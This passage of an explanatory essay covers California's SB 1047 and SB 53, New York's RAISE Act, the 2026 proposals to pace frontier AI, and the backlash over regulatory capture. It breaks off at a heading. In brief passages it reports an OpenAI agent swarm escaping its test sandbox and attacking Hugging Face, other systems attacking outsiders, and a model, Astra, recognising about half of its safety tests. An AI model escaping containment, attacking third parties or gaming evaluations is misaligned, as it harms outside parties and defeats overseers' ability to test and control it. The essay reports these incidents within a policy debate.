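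SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they intend to do about catastrophic risk and then do it. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The article *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* suggests that this milder approach made the bill more popular. It also says SB 1047 would have made companies liable for "any harms" their models caused, which is another exaggeration, since a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of the bill's rules.

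New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language modelled on SB 53. They gave up the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The revised act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Its similarity to California's law reduced the conflict between state rules that critics of SB 1047 had predicted.

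Newsom changed his position most clearly, vetoing SB 1047 but signing SB 53. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz changed less. During the debate on SB 53, OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz again raised constitutional objections.

### How much the "doomer" label mattered

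The Senate gave SB 1047 final approval by 29 votes to 9, although opponents were already calling the bill's supporters "doomers". Opposition had grown since May, when the vote was 32 to 1, but the senators who changed sides could have been responding to the label, the costs, the lobbying or changes to the text.

The best evidence that the description influenced Newsom is a phrase in his veto message. He praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same words in her letter the month before, contrasting such risks with "hypothetical existential" ones. This may be a coincidence, since officials often use such phrases. But Newsom also insisted on "empirical evidence and science", and Lofgren's suggestion that the bill's concerns were speculative probably helped make that demand sound reasonable. Her objection did have substance, because the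 evidence in 2024 was thin.

Newsom's main argument is easier to trace to the substantive objections. Li had called the bill's size and cost threshold arbitrary, Ng had asked for rules about harmful applications, and Newsom made both points. Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the veto that he had chosen Li to lead work on new rules.

Inaccurate claims about the text may have mattered more than the label. The jail claim was false, but it drew attention to the perjury clause, which legislators then deleted. Li's mistaken account of the kill switch also spread. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it and sided with Li, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely points out in *Lies and deception*, a critical account of the campaign against the bill, that OpenAI's letter then cited their opposition. This opposition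 gave Newsom prominent Democratic allies for a veto, though nobody outside his office knows how much that affected his decision.

SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047 and also dealt with catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that a frontier model could help "design the next pandemic". The bill therefore offers a rough test: if the association with doomers had been enough to sink SB 1047, it should have endangered SB 53 too. Instead the state Senate passed it 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final version. The biggest difference was that SB 53 had much smaller penalties and no release ban, compulsory audits or shutdown rule. This suggests that SB 1047's requirements for companies mattered more than what people called its supporters.

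## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with the precautions developers must take but did not limit how fast developers could make their models more capable. From late 2025, campaigners, researchers and eventually chief executives asked for such limits. Their requests ranged from an international ban that could last decades to research on how a slowdown might work. "Pacing", the word that caught on in 2026, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily halting it.

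### A ban and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed it. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories proposed no time limit, enforcer or test for whether a company was trying to build superintelligence.

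In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states.

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
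- Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers could not work on making general-purpose AI more capable, or on anything that would make violations harder to detect.
- Countries would enforce the treaty with sanctions at first, and could then use other means to disrupt a forbidden project.

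The research ban is the most unusual part, and it is meant to address improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit with about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, too few to need approval. A treaty that limited only computing power would stop working unless governments kept lowering the limit, eventually so far that they would have to monitor home computers.

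The restrictions could last for decades. Lifting them might require strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. They describe 10 per cent as a common estimate, though AI Impacts, whose survey is one of their sources, did not ask about extinction alone.

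Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, called a treaty a "non-starter" in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He pointed out that the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. He and his brother Edouard expect an emergency deal only after an AI disaster has killed people. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing, and propose building up to the treaty in stages. They would station inspectors with the chips until better verification technology exists, which the US and Chinese governments would find hard to accept in their most valuable data centres.

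### What 1,171 employees requested

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They said that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. The employees asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI research.

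They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which a person could accept while hoping never to use the option. Senior people at rival companies were willing to sign this, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

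Some signatories wanted more than the statement called for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. But only 76 comments accompanied the statement, so they are weak evidence of what the other thousand or so signatories would support.

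### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

Several incidents that summer made such warnings more credible to many people. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of its isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Systems from several other companies also attacked outsiders, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

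On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces part of the thread. Coxon wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly.

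Hindustan Times described Coxon as a safety researcher, but he said he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had helped to build the systems he was warning about. In his best-known claim, he reported his colleagues' beliefs using the word "could" and gave no probability, so the claim is compatible with a chance of 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

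According to Financial Express, Coxon also wanted AI companies to coordinate more, and raised the possibility of temporarily restricting further gains in capability if safety measures could not keep up. Pachocki had proposed something similar two days before the resignation, in an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He thought that no company was yet good enough at alignment and monitoring to keep scaling up as fast as it could. He wanted safety thresholds, coordination between countries, and companies that would slow down voluntarily when necessary.

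Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account of what people in the industry believe. He personally estimated a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, a figure Anthropic has not adopted. Financial Express reports that he also said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. He later added that the risk from current models was low, which is consistent with his estimate because the estimate depends on what companies build over the next ten years. Without that addition, readers might think he was worried about current models.

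The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He warned that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

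### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In January he had wanted to start with limited rules. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was worried that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI.

Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which can then help even more. He wrote that this had made progress "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Evidence published in November partly supported him. Mother Jones reports that METR found development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, to be very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the result. On a similar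 measure, OpenAI found only a small acceleration in its own models' progress.

His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought a similar but more capable swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Both points are fair. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence of when they will be able to seize the internet. Damage on that scale would pass the $100 billion threshold that some researchers use for a catastrophe, but would be far from extinction.

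Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

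### The three steps

Amodei wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the other companies.
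2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, which supplied Anthropic's evaluators, can't fine anyone and depends on the company for access. Its staff could publish embarrassing findings, but a company that didn't mind could carry on. Amodei partly anticipated this problem. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the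 most effective method of pacing because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

Legislation takes time, so Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A court might treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as illegal collusion, so he also wanted a waiver from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose any such waiver.

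### What the other chief executives endorsed

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly backed Amodei by that night. Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined them that weekend. Hindustan Times reported that Altman, Amodei and Musk had "all three" called for a slowdown, but the other executives' support for Amodei's plan varied a good deal.

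| | Endorsed | Qualified or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to pace the frontier; independent evaluators at OpenAI | Did not commit OpenAI to a limit on capabilities |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Thought research itself was unlikely to slow |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's general direction | Said the details still needed work |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing" and human oversight of advanced systems | Set out no limit or timetable |

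Musk's qualification greatly weakened his endorsement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing research. This might reduce misuse by customers, but recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies, where an unreleased xAI model could still help design its successor.

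Altman made the only firm commitment of the four, and it concerned inspection rather than speed. The remarks of Hassabis and Nadella, as reported in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, would fit almost any timetable. Five chief executives accepted the word "pacing" in the same weekend, but the replies are weak evidence that they would accept the same rule.

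### Could one company stop alone?

Later in September the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

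Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It approached people through its own contacts, most who agreed had something to say, and safety teams were over-represented. Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The videos therefore help explain why some insiders worry, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

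One of the interviewees, Geoffrey Irving, has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at roughly 50%. He thought Amodei was asking for too little. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said companies were exaggerating how much this is "a pure coordination problem", and that they could stop on their own.

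Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why AI companies usually don't slow down. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. But it then released Astra even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it could recognise about half of their tests.

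Irving is right that competition doesn't make stopping impossible. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can absorb a delay of some weeks, and a company with a lead can absorb a longer one. It is harder to say whether stopping would make the world safer, because rivals would carry on. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't do something this dangerous would want it to stop regardless. Amodei's case for building AI, by contrast, depends on the judgement that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer.

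### Christiano's November lectures

Christiano's warnings became more urgent in November. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if people built AI as fast as they could. This estimate assumes a race and includes takeovers without mass death. His earlier figure of 10 to 20 per cent did neither, so comparing the two doesn't show how much his view has changed.

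The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised another of his estimates as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" could exist within a year. This is an estimate of AI's capability. The chance that AI would actually overthrow a government must be lower, since a system with that power might not use it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, interprets Christiano as wanting to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. The delay would then achieve little, so he argues that companies need to improve their security before they build such a model. Mother Jones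 notes that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

### The six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a US law on frontier AI that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei added that states should generally be free to go further, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

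Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states disappears if every country pauses, and asks whether Amodei would then support one. The answer would separate Amodei's opinion of a pause from his opinion of China. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei never explains why he is confident that AI can be safe.

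Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused public releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

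In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because rivals and Anthropic's own researchers keep working during the delay. The estimate suggests that a short delay by one company would not give the world much more time, but it doesn't cover a long halt, such as Irving had in mind. It also leaves out the benefit of whatever Anthropic fixes during the delay, which was the stated purpose.

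### Comparing the proposals

| | Trigger | Who acts | What it limits | Does it bind? | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None; ends with scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Development of superintelligence | Yes, as a prohibition | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | None; starts when governments agree | US and China, then other states | Large training runs, unmonitored chips, some research | Yes, with sanctions or stronger measures | Joint leader |
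| Employees' statement, July 2026 | None set | US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | No | Not named |
| Amodei's evaluators, September | None; Anthropic committed at once | Each frontier company | Nothing directly | Only if governments require it | None |
| Amodei's democratic coordination, September | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Companies in democracies, with government support | Rate of unchecked progress | Voluntary until there is a law | Held back by chip controls |
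| Amodei's global coordination, September | Same | US and other democratic governments | Not specified | Depends on verification | Negotiating partner, if possible |
| Christiano's pause, November | Immediate, until security and alignment are ready | AI companies | Progress in frontier algorithms | Not specified | Might steal powerful models |
| Amodei's principles for a law, November | Not specified | US government | Self-improvement by AI and the pace of the frontier | Yes | Talks, alongside export controls |
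| Anthropic's delay, November | No incident | Anthropic | One training run, for at least six weeks | No | None |

The proposals to limit the pace of progress are hard to put into practice because someone has to measure that pace. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". If companies agreed, for example, that their best score on some coding test could rise by no more than ten points a year, a company could comply by neglecting that test while its models became much better at AI research. MIRI's limit on computing power is easier to check, but it would stay effective only if combined with the research ban.

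China's role in the plans is also a difficulty. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He thinks a secure American lead is what allows democracies to slow down, but China has an obvious reason to refuse a deal that preserves that lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's development. MIRI's draft would make China an equal partner and give up the American lead, which would remove China's objection but lead Washington to object. The two governments have agreed on something much smaller, and in his November essay Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

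## The backlash of September 2026

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday. By Monday night the US president had called the danger a hoax, the vice president had compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, and the head of Nvidia had said that predictions of disaster had no scientific basis. Other critics called the people who warn about AI a cult, a cartel or a front for left-wing donors. Some of these charges contradict each other, since a cultist believes his own warning and so can't be a hoaxer. A few fit particular advocates well, but none fits everyone who warned of catastrophe that month.

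### "Hoax"

Donald Trump wrote six posts about AI on 14 September, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). In one, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) prints in full, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad was "a HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, he said the people making this claim had said the same about climate change, and he called them "Revolutionaries" for an evil cause.

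The evidence is against the claim that warnings of catastrophic AI risk are a hoax, or deliberate deception. About half the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. They could be wrong, but they had nothing to gain by saying so in an anonymised questionnaire.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder interpretation the next day. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying the hoax was the idea that "we're all … going to be dead in 10 years". Few advocates had said that. Coxon had said "could", and someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade still thinks humanity will probably survive that decade.

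Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than Johnson. He said there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that AI leaders who talked about one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that he complained such fears were not grounded in science. His own estimate of zero isn't grounded in science either, and even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate settled on a higher figure, 0.12 per cent.

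Huang's practical position was closer to Amodei's than his language suggests. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports that he supported test environments, independent evaluation and oversight similar to auditing at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. He objected to halting development over risks that nobody has quantified. Trump phoned him on stage at the summit to repeat that it was "all a hoax". Raj (2026), *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, also quotes Huang as saying that "whistleblowing is fine" and that companies could pause voluntarily if they felt out of control.

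### "Trojan horse"

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance suspected instead that regulation would benefit the companies. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The two objections conflict, because the same rule can't both ruin Anthropic and protect it from competitors. Mint's *JD Vance Calls AI Regulation Appeals A ‘Trojan Horse’* reports that Vance acknowledged AI's risks and wanted "smart" rules agreed between Congress and the White House.

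PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) answers Trump's question by pointing out that industries have asked for regulation at least since American railways used federal rules to guarantee their profits in the nineteenth century. However, the article misdescribes Amodei's position when it says he called for slowing or even pausing AI development. He had written that pacing did not mean halting progress.

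David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had been making the Trojan horse argument for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. In May 2025 Sacks called uncontrollable superintelligence and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he criticised the idea of a regulator that would test and approve models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

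On 13 September, Sacks replied to Amodei, "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow the frontier themselves because they set it, and that they had a commercial reason to do so, since they would face huge liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If they refused to slow down without a law, he argued, that would expose "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also questioned METR's independence in the same post.

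Sacks's challenge was reasonable and could be tested. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that no company had named a model it would delay. Anthropic's delay in November, which no law required, met the challenge in a small way.

But the test leaves out the companies and countries that would carry on. Sacks knew this. The day after he told the two companies to go ahead with a slowdown, he said of China on CBS, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*. He can consistently welcome a slowdown by two companies while opposing a national one, but not if he also treats the companies' wish for an agreement that binds their rivals as proof of bad faith, since they had the same worry.

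### A plan for control

The Dossier, a newsletter, made the broadest version of the charge, writing that "doomers" wanted to be "gatekeepers of the AI future", that compliance costs would shut out small competitors, and that Amodei and his allies wanted an "AI cartel" and "a U.N. for AI". It called this unilateral disarmament but also complained that it would require a deal with China. Those criticisms conflict, because such a deal would make the disarmament mutual.

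In another essay, The Dossier divided the "doomers" into two camps. One consists of effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area who would rather halt AI entirely. The other is corporate, with Anthropic as the main example, and presents the danger as manageable under its own care. The newsletter granted that most people in both camps were "genuinely sincere" and that there was no secret conspiracy, but concluded that both camps wanted the right people in charge.

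The division into two camps is roughly accurate, but it undermines the conclusion, because people who want to stop frontier AI are asking for something that would destroy the corporate camp's business.

| Who | Request | Likely effect on the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations | Ends development of their main product |
| Bernie Sanders | An immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Stops their next models |
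| Hinton and Bengio | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Forbids a goal that several of them openly pursue |
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, common standards and limits on speed | Slows them but may preserve their lead |

Only Amodei's request could plausibly produce the cartel that The Dossier describes. The newsletter also wrongly says that the two camps agreed completely on fighting open-source developers. The safety researcher Nora Belrose, for example, favoured open release because she feared control by a small elite, which The Dossier also warns about.

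Truthout made the opposite mistake, reporting that the companies had advocated self-regulation rather than government oversight. But Amodei had proposed voluntary standards as a stopgap and wanted governments to require evaluators.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen made an argument about regulatory capture that doesn't require anyone to be lying. He borrowed a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who would earn more if regulation shielded them from competition to the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want from such movements because they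 are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

Fixed costs are one way this could happen. Suppose a law requires audits, security and paperwork that cost any AI company $10 million a year. That adds 0.5 per cent to the spending of a company that trains models for $2 billion a year, and 25 per cent to that of a start-up that trains them for $40 million. The large company might even welcome the law, because losing a rival could be worth more than $10 million. Garry Tan's Y Combinator made a similar complaint on behalf of start-ups when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

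The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He was answering the worry that regulation would let China overtake the United States. An estimate for the biggest companies is right for that purpose, but it doesn't show what a small company would pay.

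Warnings can also work as advertising, because a customer who hears that a model might take over the internet may conclude that it can handle his accounts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was beating OpenAI. A company in front has more to gain from a general slowdown than one that is catching up. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

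Officials may want a small, manageable industry too. Andreessen has said that members of the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that he should not fund AI start-ups. PJ Media revived the story in September 2026. It rests on Andreessen's word, and he said he was partly paraphrasing. If his account is accurate, companies wouldn't need to lobby very hard for a cartel, but it concerns what officials wanted rather than anything Amodei proposed.

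Some people who want to reduce existential risk share this worry. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the comments on *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* that he doubted supporters of regulation had thought much about how capture could undermine their aim. An *AI & Society* article summarised by Longterm Wiki argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture.

### Alexander's reply

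In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) addressed three versions of the corporate story: that companies warn of disaster to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to get their rivals regulated out of business. He called all of them clearly false and gave three reasons.

Alexander's first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' survey of mostly academic researchers, as well as Hinton and Bengio. He is slightly wrong that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Alexander's examples of people who left the companies are more persuasive. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic. Alexander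 goes too far when he says that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, because the survey included too few company staff to support a comparison.

His second reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long debate about strategy with Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO.

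This is very good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to protect Anthropic's lead. His three steps of September 2026 even resemble Hedley's plan. But this is weaker evidence about why he chose the details of his proposals, because someone can hold the same fear for 13 years and still come to prefer the remedies that suit his company.

Alexander's third reason is that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events that autumn support him, because a company that only wanted publicity could have found it in less damaging ways. Stocks fell as the alarm spread, Trump attacked Amodei by name, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI.

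The companies' treatment of other people who warn about AI is also hard to explain as part of a plot. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that companies wouldn't discourage their staff from discussing existential risk if such talk were their marketing plan. That isn't conclusive, since firms often want to control a message they also want to spread. There is better evidence in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, which reports that in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to safety nonprofits and demanded one group's communications about SB 53, an AI regulation bill that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it and the nonprofits were allies in a scheme to get AI regulated.

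### Sincerity and effect

Alexander's reply is about motive. It leaves most of Andreessen's argument unanswered, because the Baptists in that argument are sincere too. Whether a rule would favour incumbents depends on what it requires and whom it exempts.

SB 53 places its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would avoid nearly all the costs in the earlier example, although a growing company's costs would rise sharply when it crossed the threshold. The waiver from competition law that Amodei wanted is more worrying, because it would let the leading companies agree on how fast to improve their products. Such an agreement can protect their profits whether or not it makes anyone safer.

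Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, discusses a leaked document and reports that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill similar to the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on advanced AI, but weaker. He is usually sympathetic to AI safety work and found this troubling. The leak supports the claim that a large company wants to write its own regulation. But it fits the bootlegger story badly, because a bootlegger would ask for strict rules that rivals can't afford. Anthropic seems to have asked for rules it could comply with more easily, which is a more ordinary kind of lobbying.

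Critics of capture also disagree about how to respond to it. Sacks and The Dossier conclude that governments should regulate less. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies just as much but, in a statement quoted by Truthout, called for "strict regulation that protects people", with advice from independent experts and affected communities. The danger of capture is a strong reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the law, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

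### "A cult"

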